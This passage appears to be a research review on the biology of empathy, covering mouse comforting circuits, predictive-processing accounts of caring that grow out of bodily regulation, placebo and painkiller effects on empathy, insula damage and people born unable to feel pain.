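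Geng and colleagues separated pairs of mice with a transparent barrier that let the observer see, hear and smell its injured cagemate but not groom it. After 25 to 30 minutes, these observers had more of the stress hormone corticosterone than observers that could touch their cagemate. When the researchers removed the barrier, the observers groomed as much as mice that had access from the start. Burkett and colleagues' voles showed the same pattern. The stress therefore seems to build up until the animal can do something about it.

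The stress also appears to cause the grooming. Observers groomed their injured cagemates less if they had received a drug that blocks a receptor the brain uses to start its stress response. This agrees with the midazolam result, in another species and with a more specific drug. In another test, each observer met two injured cagemates in turn and groomed the second for about as long as the first. So grooming probably declined because the recipient felt better rather than because the groomer was tired.

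The route begins with vasopressin neurons in the hypothalamus's paraventricular nucleus, which also controls the body's hormonal response to stress. These neurons connect to cells with vasopressin receptors in the central amygdala, a region better known for its role in fear and appetite. Those cells connect to the ventral tegmental area (VTA), as the MPOA's parental cells do. Removing the vasopressin neurons, or reducing the number of receptors in that part of the amygdala, made observers less stressed by a cagemate's pain and less likely to groom that cagemate. Mice born without the receptor were as sociable as normal mice in standard tests, but they avoided a cagemate in pain when they could choose an uninjured one instead. They evidently noticed the difference but lacked whatever turns it into a reason to approach.

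The amygdala cells became active when an observer met an injured cagemate, and more sharply whenever the observer started to groom. Switching the cells on with light made mice groom even uninjured cagemates, though they licked the neck only if it was injured. The cells apparently supply the urge to groom, and other information directs it. But mice that were alone when the researchers switched on the cells licked the air, so part of the cells' role may be to drive the tongue.

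But they must do more than trigger licking. When Geng and colleagues stimulated the branch to the VTA, mice preferred the part of the cage where this happened, so the stimulation was rewarding. Silencing the branch reduced grooming. The path therefore connects a shared bad feeling to an action that feels good, the link that the perception-action model leaves vague. That would give a mouse a reason to approach a companion whose pain upsets it, and to keep returning until the companion recovers.

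The mice didn't need oxytocin to comfort their cagemates, since those unable to make it did so normally. They could have compensated for its absence as they grew up, as the voles without oxytocin receptors may have done, but blocking the receptors in the amygdala of normal adult mice made no difference either. Fadok cautions that oxytocin may still matter for other kinds of care. It may also act elsewhere in the brain, as it does in the cingulate of consoling voles.

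Most of the experiments used male mice, and vasopressin often works differently in females, although switching on the amygdala cells made both sexes groom. All the mice were cagemates, so the experiments didn't test how mice respond to strangers. Fadok adds that nobody knows which senses activate the vasopressin neurons, or which of the VTA's several cell types receive the signal. Corticosterone was measured only once, at the end, which can't show how two animals' feelings changed from moment to moment.

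Caring can fail in several separate ways, which may be the most useful part of this for someone trying to build a caring machine. Fadok points out that an animal might not detect distress, might detect it without being aroused, might be aroused without acting, or might act and find it unrewarding. All four would look like indifference from the outside.

### Is it still concern if helping relieves the helper?

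In Geng and colleagues' study, mice feel better after comforting a cagemate. They could be grooming the cagemate to relieve their own stress, which would make their motive personal distress and the cagemate's comfort a side effect. Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues left both possibilities open in 2011, when they wrote that rats free a cagemate to end distress, "either their own or that of the trapped rat".

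Preston and de Waal think it is a mistake to insist on choosing between wanting the noise to stop and wanting the caller to feel better. Distress calls evolved because they are unpleasant to hear, so animals with either motive will usually do the same thing. Feeling relief after helping also doesn't show that the helper was seeking relief. A father is enormously relieved to find his lost daughter because he wanted to find her.

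An animal that only wants to relieve its own distress should take an easier way to feel better if it has one, while an animal concerned for the other should keep trying to help. In most of these experiments, the helper had no real way out, because it had to stay in the same box as the sufferer. Geng and colleagues' choice test came closest to offering one. Normal mice could sit beside an uninjured cagemate, but they spent more time beside the one in pain. Wire bars separated them from it, so they could sniff it and touch noses but not groom it properly. Their preference counts against a simple wish to get away from something unpleasant, though the prospect of a reward may still have drawn them.

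In another experiment, Geng and colleagues put the divider back between an observer and its injured cagemate and stimulated the observer's branch to the VTA. The observer's corticosterone stayed near the normal level, although it hadn't groomed its cagemate, which was presumably in as much pain as before. So the relief depends on activity in the observer's brain and not directly on the other animal's recovery. An ordinary mouse can't stimulate its own VTA, so helping may be its best way to get the same effect. A machine might have a much easier way, such as switching off its own microphone, unless its designer tied the relief to the other's recovery.

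Researchers could use the same equipment to distinguish the two motives. They could stimulate the branch while the divider is in place, so that the observer stays calm, then switch off the light and remove the divider. If the observer's own stress makes it help, it should groom its cagemate less than an observer that wasn't stimulated. If it grooms just as much, the cagemate's pain must matter to it in some other way. The researchers would have to check that the effects of the light had worn off, and that the observer didn't become stressed again as soon as the two met.

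## How might concern for others grow out of regulating one's own body?

Geng and colleagues' mice were less stressed after comforting an injured cagemate. If empathy came from parenting, that relief may just be one of the mechanisms that evolved to make animals help. Some researchers think the connection between an animal's own body and its concern for others is much more fundamental. In their account, others come to matter to a mammal because, from birth, they largely determine how warm, well fed and calm it is. The account builds on predictive processing, a general theory of the brain.

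### Predicting the body's signals

A man who lifts a milk carton he wrongly thinks is full will jerk it into the air because his brain predicted the weight and prepared his muscles for it. According to predictive processing, brains constantly predict the signals they are about to receive from every sense, compare the predictions with what arrives, and use the difference, called the prediction error, to correct themselves.

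How much an error should change the prediction depends on how reliable it is. A shape in fog should change someone's mind less than the same shape in daylight. Researchers call this reliability precision, and statisticians define it as 1 divided by the variance. A simple update rule is:

*new estimate* = *old estimate* + *w* × (*signal* − *old estimate*)

The part in brackets is the prediction error, and *w* is its weight. The weight equals the precision of the signal divided by the sum of the precisions of the signal and the old estimate.

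Suppose a woman's brain estimates her blood sugar at 5.0 millimoles per litre, while signals from her body suggest 4.0. The error is −1.0. If the old estimate has a precision of 4 and the signal has a precision of 1, *w* is 1/5, or 0.2, and the new estimate is 4.8. If the signal is much more reliable, with a precision of 16, *w* is 16/20, or 0.8, and the new estimate is 4.2. So the same signal could leave her slightly hungry or very hungry, depending on how much weight her brain gives it.

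But knowing that her blood sugar is low doesn't raise it. *The role of interoceptive inference in theory of mind* (Ondobaka, Kilner and Friston, 2017) describes two ways to remove a prediction error. The brain can change its prediction to match the signals, as in this example, or it can act on the body to make the signals match the prediction, which is called active inference. The woman's brain also has a more basic expectation, which hardly changes, that her blood sugar will stay near 5.0. Her body therefore releases stored fuel, and she walks to the fridge.

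This basic expectation works more like a goal than a prediction, since her brain keeps it despite contrary evidence and acts to make it true. Natural selection presumably fixed it, because animals that came to expect fatally low blood sugar would have left few descendants. Predictive processing is better at explaining how an animal pursues such goals than why it has them.

Interoceptive inference, whose main proponents include the neuroscientist Anil Seth, applies the same idea to feelings. An early statement of it, *Extending predictive processing to the body* (2013), treats emotion as the brain's inference about signals from inside the body. For example, someone whose heart is pounding after running upstairs attributes it to exertion, while someone whose heart is pounding after hearing a noise downstairs at night feels afraid. The signal from the heart may be much the same in both cases,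 but the brain explains it differently, and the feeling differs too.

The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and the neuroscientist Kyle Simmons proposed that these predictions come from parts of the cingulate cortex, the front of the insula and the prefrontal cortex (Atzil and Barrett, 2017, *Social regulation of allostasis*). These regions send signals that adjust the heart, hormones and immune system. They also send a forecast of how the body will feel to an area further back in the insula, which receives signals from the body. Any mismatch between the forecast and those signals goes back as a prediction error. The regions that issue the predictions have many output cells but only a weakly developed layer for amplifying incoming signals, so they seem better suited to controlling the body than to monitoring it. This arrangement would make allostasis possible, for example by adjusting blood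 pressure as a person stands up so that they don't faint.

The anterior cingulate cortex is part of this system, and Carrillo and colleagues found cells there in rats that respond both to the rat's own pain and to another rat's. We would expect this overlap if animals respond to others using the system that regulates their own bodies. But the overlap is weak evidence for this because the cingulate has so many functions.

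### From one's own shivering to someone else's

Ondobaka and colleagues extend this account from one's own body to other people. Suppose a woman at a bus stop sees a stranger shivering. To regulate her own body, her brain already uses a model that connects being cold with shivering and wanting to go indoors. It can apply the same model to the stranger. He is behaving as she would if she were cold, so he is probably cold and probably wants to go inside. This is close to Preston and de Waal's perception-action model, but here the observer's own representations have a more specific function, which is to predict what the other person will do.

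In her own body, however, predicting a shiver helps produce one. If her brain gave the model's predictions their usual weight, she might start shivering on a warm day. Ondobaka and colleagues therefore think the brain has to give less weight to errors from its own body while it uses the model to understand someone else. She might feel a slight chill if the weight were partly reduced, but if it were near zero, she might know that he was cold without feeling any chill herself. State matching and cognitive empathy could then use the same model with different weights, which might also explain why psychopathy can impair one more than the other.

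Inner states are harder to read than movements. When a man reaches for a cup, he and anyone watching can both see his hand, so the watcher can easily relate the movement to her own. But people can't see their own pupils dilate, and much of what happens inside a body never shows on the outside. The signs that do show are ambiguous, since a red face might mean embarrassment, a fever or a hot room. Ondobaka and colleagues expect people to rely more on what someone does than on signs like these. Someone who is touched gently on the arm may therefore rely more on the touch than on the other person's wide pupils.

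So people need a way to connect their own inner states with other people's outward signs. Ondobaka and colleagues suggest that people learn this connection early in life, from those they become attached to.

### What an infant learns from its carers

A newborn can't feed itself and is bad at keeping warm and calming down, so its carers do most of this for it. Each feed pairs a change inside the baby, such as a rise in blood sugar, with a particular carer's voice, face and smell. According to Atzil and Barrett, the baby's brain learns this pattern and starts to use the carer's presence to predict what will happen in the baby's body.

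The update rule gives a rough idea of how this could work. Let 0 mean that the baby expects no relief when it hears its mother's voice, and 1 that it is certain of relief. If *w* is 0.2, its expectation rises to 0.2 after one feed, 0.36 after two and about 0.89 after ten. If relief follows the voice only half the time, the expectation hovers around 0.5, so a consistent carer is easier to learn about. Because hunger feels bad and relief feels good, the baby's concept of its carer comes to include those feelings. *What Is Social about Autism?* extends this account by describing well-coordinated exchanges between parent and child as a way of regulating the child's body that both find rewarding.

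In *Mentalizing homeostasis*, Fotopoulou and Tsakiris (2017) make the more radical claim that carers shape even an infant's basic feeling of having a body. A child who scrapes her knee often looks at her parent before reacting, as though the parent could tell her how much it hurts. They also cite an experiment with infants under six months old. When mothers walked while holding their babies, the babies stopped crying and their heart rates fell rapidly, compared with when the mothers held them sitting down. Mouse pups calmed down in a similar way. A mother presumably understands her baby equally well whether she is sitting or walking, so the effect seems to come from what her body does rather than from what she knows.

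A baby also has to learn which sensations come from its own body. It can do this partly by noticing which ones occur together, such as the feeling and the sight of its arm moving. But its parents' bodies produce regular combinations too. If a father giggles whenever he tickles his daughter, she may come to experience the giggle and the tickle as parts of one event. Fotopoulou and Tsakiris argue that an infant's model of its own body therefore includes its carers' bodies, and that moments when they are out of sync help the infant tell its own body from theirs.

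Atzil and Barrett agree with much of this but think that a carer's understanding matters as well. Mothers with postnatal depression often look after their babies physically but are less attuned to them, and their children develop differently, both socially and emotionally. This suggests that understanding matters, but mothers and children also share genes, which could contribute to the difficulties of both. The two pairs also disagree about touch. Fotopoulou and Tsakiris think humans have a separate nerve pathway for affectionate touch, which a robot's touch does not activate. Atzil and Barrett think the insula responds to human touch because people have learned that it comes with food, warmth and comfort. If they are right, a baby that got all of these from a machine might come to find the machine's touch comforting.

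There isn't much direct evidence from humans. *Development of interoception* describes a mother's affectionate touch only as a potential mechanism. *The association between early regulatory problems and adult peer relationship quality* links excessive crying and trouble feeding or sleeping, which affect roughly 20% of infants, to peer relationships in adulthood through the brain system that senses and regulates the body. This fits the account, but the infants' brains may have differed from the start, and someone can have good friendships without much concern for people outside them.

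### How much of this is innate?

Atzil and Barrett think an infant can develop the brain's capacities for social life with only a body that needs regulating, a brain that learns what regulates it, and someone who does the regulating. They deny that these capacities come from inborn modules. In an interview with Early Childhood Matters (2026), Atzil contrasts human infants with animals that are born with a mature brain and already know what to eat and how to avoid predators.

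One of their arguments is that newborns' brains lack the long-range networks that adults use in social life. But a network can be innate and still develop late, as teeth do.

*Rodent models of early adversity* describes attachment, in the psychiatrist John Bowlby's theory, as an innate drive to bond with a carer, which keeps the infant close by. Bowlby drew on imprinting in birds, which *Social Regulation of Negative Valence Systems During Development* gives as an example of rapid attachment. A newly hatched gosling will follow a large moving object that has never fed or warmed it, so it can't have learned that the object is useful.

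The psychologist Harry Harlow's experiments with infant monkeys are harder to interpret. The monkeys clung to a cloth-covered dummy rather than a wire one, even when the wire one supplied their milk. This rules out the idea that infants become attached to whoever feeds them. Atzil and Barrett could reply that soft contact also regulates an infant's body, for example by calming it. That may well be true, but if everything an infant finds comforting counts as regulation, no experiment could show that infants become attached for any other reason.

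In mice, much of the machinery for care seems to be innate. When Wu and colleagues switched on the galanin cells of virgin males, the males groomed pups, although they had never looked after any before. Upbringing still matters. Female rats born to mothers who give little care become attentive mothers themselves if researchers place them with attentive foster mothers, which genes alone can't explain. Most likely, innate circuits make care possible in rodents, and experience adjusts how strongly those circuits respond.

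### Comforted mice and isolated mice

Two studies from 2026 tested how experience affects comforting. The first, *Experience-dependent modulation of prosocial touch in mice*, comes from the UCLA group that linked comforting to parental cells. The researchers stressed male mice by confining them for 30 minutes, then put each one back in his home cage with a companion for an hour. Some companions could touch and groom him, while others were behind a wire mesh, where he could see, hear and smell them but not touch them. A day or two later, the researchers stressed a different cagemate and put it with him. The 24 males that had received comforting touch groomed this cagemate longer and more often than the 20 that had not.

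Touch seems to have been important. Males that had received more grooming later gave more, but the amount of sniffing or other contact they had received made no clear difference. The researchers also gave some males a drug that dulled their sense of touch during the comforting by acting on nerves outside the brain. The 12 males given the drug later groomed stressed cagemates less than the 11 given salt water did, even though companions had groomed both groups about equally. Both sides of the dispute about touch could explain this result.

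Perhaps a mouse that has been comforted while stressed learns what grooming does for a stressed mouse. That would fit Ondobaka and colleagues' idea that animals understand others through their own bodily states. The males didn't sniff or huddle with others more than usual, or groom unstressed cagemates more, which suggests they hadn't simply learned that other mice are useful. They also weren't just repaying a favour, because males tested with their original helper groomed it about as much as others groomed a cagemate that had never helped them.

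Other results give less support to the idea that mice learn to comfort. Males that had given comfort did not give more of it later, and the researchers think the behaviour is largely innate. Females groomed one another much less than males did, and receiving comfort did not significantly change how much they gave. The people who scored the videos knew which group each mouse belonged to, which could have exaggerated the differences. The mice were also adults, and the effect was not shown to last more than two days, so it may have little to do with how upbringing shapes an animal.

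Lee, Lu and Zuo (2026), in *Adolescent Social Isolation Induces Persistent Impairments in Emotional Discrimination and Helping Behavior*, housed some mice alone from weaning, at 21 days old, until they were about three months old. Mice raised in groups groomed a stressed mouse much more than an unstressed one. Unlike Burkett and colleagues' voles, they did this for strangers as much as for cagemates. The isolated mice groomed a stressed mouse no more than an unstressed one.

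The isolated mice also seemed unable to tell which mouse was stressed. In another test, each mouse could visit two strangers in wire cups. The researchers had just confined one of the strangers for 30 minutes. Ten group-raised mice spent more time with the stressed stranger, while nine isolated mice showed no preference. Two weeks alone after weaning was enough to cause both problems. At least two months of company afterwards did not clearly fix either. But each test used eight or nine mice, so the researchers could have missed a partial recovery. Twelve other mice spent two weeks alone as adults. They still preferred the stressed stranger in the cup test but did not groom stressed mice more, so a mouse can notice distress without trying to relieve it.

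Isolation may have made the mice afraid of others, since they often froze in front of the cups. But two months of company stopped the freezing without clearly restoring the comforting, so fear probably isn't the whole explanation.

It is also unclear whether the isolated mice lacked bodily regulation. They had spent their infancy with their mothers and could feed themselves by the time they were isolated. Lee and colleagues suggest that they may have missed play, which could teach young mice to read and respond to one another. A defender of the bodily account could reply that animals still regulate one another after infancy, for instance by huddling for warmth. Some evidence suggests that the young depend on their mothers for a long time even in species with mature newborns. *Affiliative behaviours regulate allostasis development and shape biobehavioural trajectories in horses* cites studies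 in which abruptly separating foals from their mothers at four to six months had lasting effects on the foals' behaviour and physiology.

Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by raising young mice alone but giving some of them warmth and gentle stroking from a machine. If those mice grew up to comfort others normally, that would suggest bodily regulation is what matters most. If only mice that had played with others grew up to do so, that would be evidence against the bodily regulation account.

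### Caring about someone who is no use

If a child learns that other people keep her fed, warm and calm, she has a reason to keep them nearby and in good condition, much as a taxi driver has a reason to look after his car. But that doesn't give her a reason to feel empathic concern for a dying stranger who can do nothing for her.

The account also explains the infant's side of the relationship better than the parent's. An infant needs its parent for food and warmth, so it makes sense that the infant becomes attached. But most of the concern in that relationship comes from the parent, who doesn't need the baby for either. She may find it rewarding to calm her baby, but then we need to know why.

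People do seem able to start by valuing others for the relief they bring and end up valuing them for themselves, as a miser may start by wanting money for what it buys and end up wanting money for itself. But the learning rule that builds up an expectation of relief also lowers it when the relief stops. If the baby's expectation has reached 0.89 and its mother's voice then stops bringing relief, the expectation falls to about 0.10 after ten disappointments. If caring about a friend were only an expectation of benefit, people would lose interest soon after a stroke left the friend unable to do anything for them, yet many go on caring for years.

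The woman at the bus stop works out that the stranger is cold by using the model that regulates her own body. If her brain gives the resulting errors less weight but doesn't ignore them, his being cold is also a small problem for her. She could then be trying to reduce *A* + *kB*, where *A* is the error in her own bodily state, *B* is the error she infers in his, and *k* is how much his counts. The formula doesn't include the stranger's usefulness to her. Yoshida and Man's simulated agents use a similar arrangement, called homeostatic coupling. One reason *k* might be above zero, suggested by Fotopoulou and Tsakiris's work, is that she first learned to model her own body when it was not fully distinct from her carers' bodies.

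Looking at her phone until the bus came would not reduce *B*. If it did, her response would be personal distress rather than concern. In predictive processing, the brain estimates the hidden causes of what it perceives, and here the cause is a cold man. Nothing has warmed him up since she looked away, so her best estimate is that he is still cold. To reduce *B* without deceiving herself, she has to lend him her coat or at least find out that he is all right. This is probably the account's best explanation of how bodily regulation could turn into concern for someone who is no use to her.

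It still doesn't explain why *k* should stay above zero. As she gets better at modelling her own body, she should learn that a stranger's cold doesn't make her any colder. A torturer with a negative *k* could use the same model to work out what hurts. And if *A* becomes large enough, *kB* may hardly affect what she does. In Cao and colleagues' experiments, hunger made mice attack pups, although it seems to have acted directly on the parental circuit.

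Something has to keep *k* from falling, as natural selection maintains the expectation of a normal blood sugar. Parental care is the obvious candidate, since a newborn takes food, heat and sleep from its mother and does almost nothing to regulate her body.

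## Does empathy depend on feeling one's own body?

If people understand others by using the system that regulates their own bodies, someone who senses little in their own body should also feel little empathy for others. Researchers have looked for this link in brain scans and in tests of how well people sense their own heartbeat. They have also reduced people's pain to see whether their empathy falls too, which is better evidence because it can show whether one affects the other. The strongest challenge to the idea comes from the few people who have never felt physical pain.

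### Felt and observed pain in the scanner

In 2004, Tania Singer and colleagues scanned the brains of 16 women while each woman's partner sat beside the scanner. Both had an electrode on one hand, and a signal showed which of them was about to get a shock and whether it would hurt. The front of the insula and part of the anterior cingulate cortex became more active whether the woman or her partner was in pain. Areas that register where and how something affects the body, including the back of the insula, responded only to her own pain. Women who scored higher on empathy questionnaires had more activity in the shared regions. So the women seemed to share how unpleasant their partners' pain was without feeling anything in their own hands.

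The basic finding holds up well. *Shared and distinct functional networks for empathy and pain processing* (2020) pooled brain scans of 1,112 people who saw others in painful and harmless situations. The front of the insula and a neighbouring part of the cingulate were among the regions that responded most consistently to others' pain.

But two experiences can activate the same region for different reasons. *Somatic and vicarious pain are represented by dissociable multivariate brain patterns* (Krishnan et al., 2016) therefore compared patterns of activity across the whole brain. In the study, 28 volunteers felt three levels of heat on the forearm or foot, and also looked at photographs of injured hands and feet. A pattern that earlier studies had linked to felt pain distinguished the hottest level from the mildest in every volunteer, but it didn't increase with the severity of the injuries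 in the photographs. The researchers then trained a program to find a pattern that did increase with severity. This new pattern distinguished the worst injuries from the mildest in 89% of volunteers for hands and 100% for feet, but it barely responded to heat. The two patterns were essentially unrelated, with a correlation of −0.03.

This is weaker evidence against the idea of shared feeling than it looks. Nobody was in pain in front of the volunteers, and the researchers asked them to imagine the injuries happening to their own bodies. So the experiment arguably compared felt pain with imagined pain, and feeling for another person may differ from both. A scan could also miss individual cells that respond to both kinds of pain, like those in the rat cingulate.

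Still, Krishnan and colleagues point out that when earlier studies did find a shared pattern, it also appeared when people felt disgust or were treated unfairly. An observer may therefore share a general sense that something bad is happening. The name "pain matrix", which researchers often use for these regions, may also be misleading. A team at University College London found that the regions were active even in people who cannot feel pain. The team's senior author, John Wood, warned in Medical Xpress (2016) against treating such correlations as causes.

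The scans are therefore evidence about affective empathy, but they don't show how much of the shared feeling is bodily or whether the women wanted to help their partners.

### Does it help to feel one's own heartbeat?

The most common test of interoception asks people to count their heartbeats for a set time without taking their pulse. Researchers then compare the count with a recording, usually with a formula like this:

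*accuracy* = 1 − |*recorded beats* − *counted beats*| / *recorded beats*

In a heartbeat-counting test, a person who counts 45 of 60 beats scores 0.75. If bodily feeling underlies empathy, people with high scores should be more empathic. In four experiments, Ainley, Maister and Tsakiris (2015, *Heartfelt empathy?*) compared heartbeat scores with empathy questionnaires, a test of reading emotions from photographs of eyes, and a task of tracking what somebody else can see. They found no association between heartbeat scores and any of these measures. Tsakiris also argues that carers shape an infant's feeling of having a body, so he had no obvious reason to want this result.

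Other studies do link empathy to sensing one's own body. *Chronic Pain Modulates Empathic Responses in People with Spinal Cord Injury* (2025) cites a study in which people who were more sensitive to their bodies felt more compassion for others in pain. In *Dissociating cognitive and affective empathy across psychopathy dimensions* (2023), people who believed they sensed their bodies accurately had more cognitive empathy but no more affective empathy. The same paper cites a systematic review that linked accuracy in sensing the body to taking another person's perspective in emotional situations. This pattern is strange for the bodily account, because the body should matter more for sharing a feeling than for working out what it is.

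The confusion may come partly from the counting task. A man who feels nothing in his chest but knows that a resting heart beats about once a second could guess 60 beats for a minute and get a perfect score. *Interoception* (2023) criticises the field for relying on poor measures, and some researchers now tell participants to report only the beats they actually feel. An alternative is to play tones and ask whether they are in time with the person's heart. Knowing the normal heart rate doesn't help with that task, but the person has to compare a sound with a sensation, which is a different skill from feeling the sensation. Because the measures have these flaws, studies that find no link between sensing one's heartbeat and empathy are weak evidence that no link exists.

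Even if people who feel their hearts clearly are kinder, the reason might be something else, such as being more attentive in general. Richard Piech and colleagues tested this in a 2017 paper titled *People with higher interoceptive sensitivity are more altruistic, but improving interoception does not increase altruism*. A short period of practice at sensing the body may be too little to change how someone treats others, but this is the kind of experiment the bodily account needs, and the result did not support it.

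### Dulling people's own pain

Experiments on pain have been more encouraging. In 2015, Markus Rütgen and colleagues gave people an inactive pill and told them it was a strong painkiller. In this kind of experiment, researchers strengthen the belief by secretly weakening the electric shocks they give after the pill. Many people then feel less pain even when the shocks return to full strength, an effect called placebo analgesia. In a brain-scanning experiment with 102 participants, those with placebo analgesia also reported less empathy for another person who was apparently receiving shocks, and the front of their insula and part of their cingulate responded less.

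Placebo pain relief depends partly on the body's own opioids. In a second experiment with 50 participants, Rütgen and colleagues gave some of them naltrexone, a drug that blocks opioid receptors. It cancelled the pain relief and brought empathy back towards normal, so the placebo's effects on pain and empathy probably share a mechanism.

The size of the effect on empathy is now in doubt. Cohen's *d* measures such effects as the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread within a group. In the earlier experiments, *d* was between 0.62 and 0.79 for people's own pain and between 0.44 and 0.76 for empathy. Hartmann, Forbes and colleagues (2022), in *Placebo Analgesia Reduces Costly Prosocial Helping to Lower Another Person's Pain*, used a very similar method with 45 people in each group. The placebo again reduced people's own pain, but the effects on empathy were between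 0.04 and 0.15 and could easily have been due to chance.

The same experiment also tested helping, which makes it more relevant to concern than most. Each participant met a stranger, actually an actor, who was due to receive six painful shocks in each round. The participant could spare the stranger between one and five of them by squeezing a handle hard enough. People who had taken the placebo helped less often than the control group when they could prevent only one shock, but about equally often when they could prevent more. The placebo group also squeezed slightly less hard, with an average force of 0.43 compared with 0.44 on the researchers' scale.

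Hartmann and colleagues suggest that people feel obliged to help when they can do a lot of good, so a painkiller makes little difference. They also report an exploratory analysis in which reduced sharing of the stranger's feelings explained the reduction in helping. That analysis is hard to reconcile with the main result, since the placebo group didn't report significantly less shared feeling. It also relies on differences between individuals, and someone who rates their own pain low may simply rate everything low.

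Placebos also have a general weakness as evidence here, because a person who believes that a pill has made shocks harmless may take someone else's shocks less seriously without any change in how they share feelings. In *Shared effects of the opioid antagonist naltrexone on first-hand and empathic pain* (2026), Braunstein, Rütgen and Lamm tried to avoid this problem by giving 35 people naltrexone and telling them that the pill would improve the brain scan. Each person came twice, once for naltrexone and once for an inactive pill.

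Naltrexone blocks the body's own painkillers, so it should have made the shocks hurt more. Instead, people rated their own shocks as less painful (*d* = −0.43) and felt less bad when another person seemed to receive them (*d* = −0.36). Their estimates of how much the other person was suffering didn't change significantly. The drug also had no clear effect on how long they could keep a hand in cold water. Felt pain and shared unpleasantness changed together, which is somewhat reassuring, but both fell when they should have risen, so the result needs repeating before anyone relies heavily on it. Braunstein and colleagues add that their laboratory ran all the earlier placebo experiments they rely on. Other researchers have found that paracetamol, an ordinary painkiller, reduces empathy too.

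Other ways of reducing pain give mixed results. *Hypnotic analgesia reduces brain responses to pain seen in others* (2017) found a similar effect on the brain with hypnosis. *Placebo Effect on Modulating Empathic Pain* (2020) found less activity at the back of the insula, which in Singer's experiment had responded only to the women's own pain. But in *Placebo Analgesia Does Not Reduce Empathy for Naturalistic Depictions of Others’ Pain* (Hartmann, Riva and colleagues, 2021), a placebo gel on one hand did not reduce empathy for pain in 45 people. If reducing pain does reduce empathy, the effect seems to involve how bad pain feels in general more than the sensations in a particular hand.

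Placebo painkillers also affect some sensations other than pain, but not all of them. In *Placebo Analgesia Does Not Generalize From Pain to Interoceptive Abilities* (2026), Hartmann, Proposito and colleagues cite work by Rütgen's team in which a placebo painkiller made unpleasant touch less unpleasant and reduced empathy for it, but had no such effect on pleasant touch. They also report that 88 people from the helping experiment took a heartbeat-counting test during the same session. The placebo had made their shocks hurt less, but it didn't change how accurately they counted their heartbeats. Feeling one's own body evidently involves several abilities, and a placebo painkiller doesn't reduce them all. The painkiller experiments support a link between how bad pain or unpleasant touch feels to a person and their affective empathy for someone else who feels it. They don't show such a link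 for hunger, warmth or heartbeat, which are central to the theory of interoceptive inference.

### Silencing the insula, or losing it

The insula receives signals from inside the body, so silencing it is an obvious way to test whether empathy depends on those signals. In 2018, Morgan Rogers-Carter, John Christianson and colleagues tried this in rats, giving an adult male a choice between two unfamiliar males, one of which had just received foot shocks. The test rat spent more time with the stressed male if the strangers were juveniles, but avoided him if they were adults. Silencing the test rat's insula abolished both tendencies, and blocking oxytocin receptors there also disrupted them.

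The insula therefore appears to help a rat use another's distress in deciding what to do, rather than simply making it kinder. The decision also depends on the other rat's age. In 2019, the same laboratory traced adults' approach to stressed juveniles to a pathway from the insula to the nucleus accumbens. When the researchers inhibited this pathway, adults no longer preferred stressed juveniles. When they stimulated it, adults explored juveniles more, but not other adults. The parental account would predict this attraction to distressed young animals, and the attraction depends on a region central to the bodily account.

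Stewart Cox and colleagues (2022) tested helping more directly than the experiment on sniffing stressed juveniles did, by letting rats release a companion from water. Rats helped less when the researchers silenced the front of the insula, though they were as interested in company as before. However, neither study showed that silencing the insula had changed how the rats felt their own bodies. The region also receives information from the outside world, so it may contribute to helping in some other way.

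Damage to the human insula raises the same problem. Xiaosi Gu and colleagues showed photographs of people in pain to patients in Beijing. Compared with nine patients with damage elsewhere and 14 people with intact brains, three patients whose surgeons had removed tumours from the front of the insula were worse at judging the pain and responded to it less. Mount Sinai announced in *Researchers Identify Area Of The Brain That Processes Empathy* (2012) that this area is the centre of human empathy and that other areas are not, but three patients are far too few to support that claim.

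In a larger group from Anhui, 17 patients with tumours mostly confined to the insula made more mistakes than 17 patients with tumours elsewhere in judging whether a pictured hand or foot was in pain, recognising facial expressions, and working out what someone with a hidden face was feeling. They also described themselves as less concerned about others, but not as less prone to personal distress. Most of these tasks have right answers, so they measure cognitive empathy at least as much as the sharing of feelings, and the insula seems to matter for both.

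Insula damage could impair empathy without affecting bodily feeling if it made people miss the signs of others' distress. *Social cognitive function in stroke survivors* (2025) describes a study of 27 people with strokes in the right half of the brain. Those who lost affective empathy tended to have damage to the front of the insula or to the temporal pole, a region further down. All of them also had trouble understanding emotion in voices, which may be why some of them didn't share others' distress. That can't be the whole explanation, since other patients had the same trouble with voices and kept their empathy.

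*Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage* describes a man who still found pain distressing after losing most of the insula on both sides, along with much of the anterior cingulate and the amygdala. The paper also notes that insula damage has made some patients less sensitive to pain and others more so. So a patient with insula damage who stops responding to others' pain may still feel their own.

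### People who have never felt pain

A few people are born with congenital insensitivity to pain. They can break a bone or burn a hand without feeling pain. If people need their own experience of pain to recognise it or care about it in others, those with this condition should be unable to do so.

In *Is pain the price of empathy?* (2006), Nicolas Danziger and colleagues studied patients born unable to feel pain. When the patients read or heard descriptions of painful situations, they rated the pain about as highly as other people did, and they were about as likely to see pain in a person's face. But when they watched video clips of injuries in which nobody could be seen or heard reacting, their pain ratings were lower and varied more from person to person, and the clips upset them less.

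This makes sense if we imagine a woman with the condition watching a clip of a car door closing on a man's finger. She has learned that this hurts, and if he screams she can tell that it hurts a lot. But if the clip shows only the finger and the door, most viewers can draw on a memory of how it feels, which she lacks. Patients with more emotional empathy gave higher pain ratings. The comparison group showed no such relationship, presumably because people who have felt pain don't need unusual empathy to recognise it.

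In 2009, Danziger's team scanned the brains of 13 patients who had never felt pain and 13 other people while they looked at injuries and pained faces. Jarrett (2009) reports in *The empathic powers of those who can't feel pain* that the patients' insula and cingulate became active just as the others' did. This activity can't have been a replay of the patients' own pain, since they had never felt any. Danziger and colleagues suggest that it reflected how emotionally important the sight was. It may also have drawn on grief or rejection, which the patients had felt and which activate some of the same regions. More activity in these regions went with more bodily arousal, such as sweating or a faster pulse, in the comparison group but not in the patients.

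The patients seem to have compensated by thinking about the other person's point of view. Patients with more empathy had more activity in midline brain regions that people use to work out what others are feeling, a relationship absent in the comparison group. Medical Xpress' *I feel your pain* (2009) adds that the patients' visual areas responded less than other people's, which the researchers interpreted as a sign that the sight of pain aroused the patients less.

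This is strong evidence against the idea that a person must have felt pain to recognise it or be moved by it. People who have felt pain do seem quicker to respond when the injury is the only clue. But these patients still get hungry, tired and frightened, and their parents comforted them as infants, so the evidence doesn't rule out the broader claim that empathy grows out of bodily regulation. *Hypnotic analgesia reduces brain responses to pain seen in others* also points out that a brain that develops without pain may organise itself differently. An adult who suddenly lost the ability to feel pain might not empathise as well.

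Danziger's team didn't test whether the patients help people as readily as others do, but Hartmann and colleagues' handle would be a good way to find out. If a patient squeezed it as hard as other people do to spare a stranger pain, that would show that this kind of concern doesn't require having felt pain.

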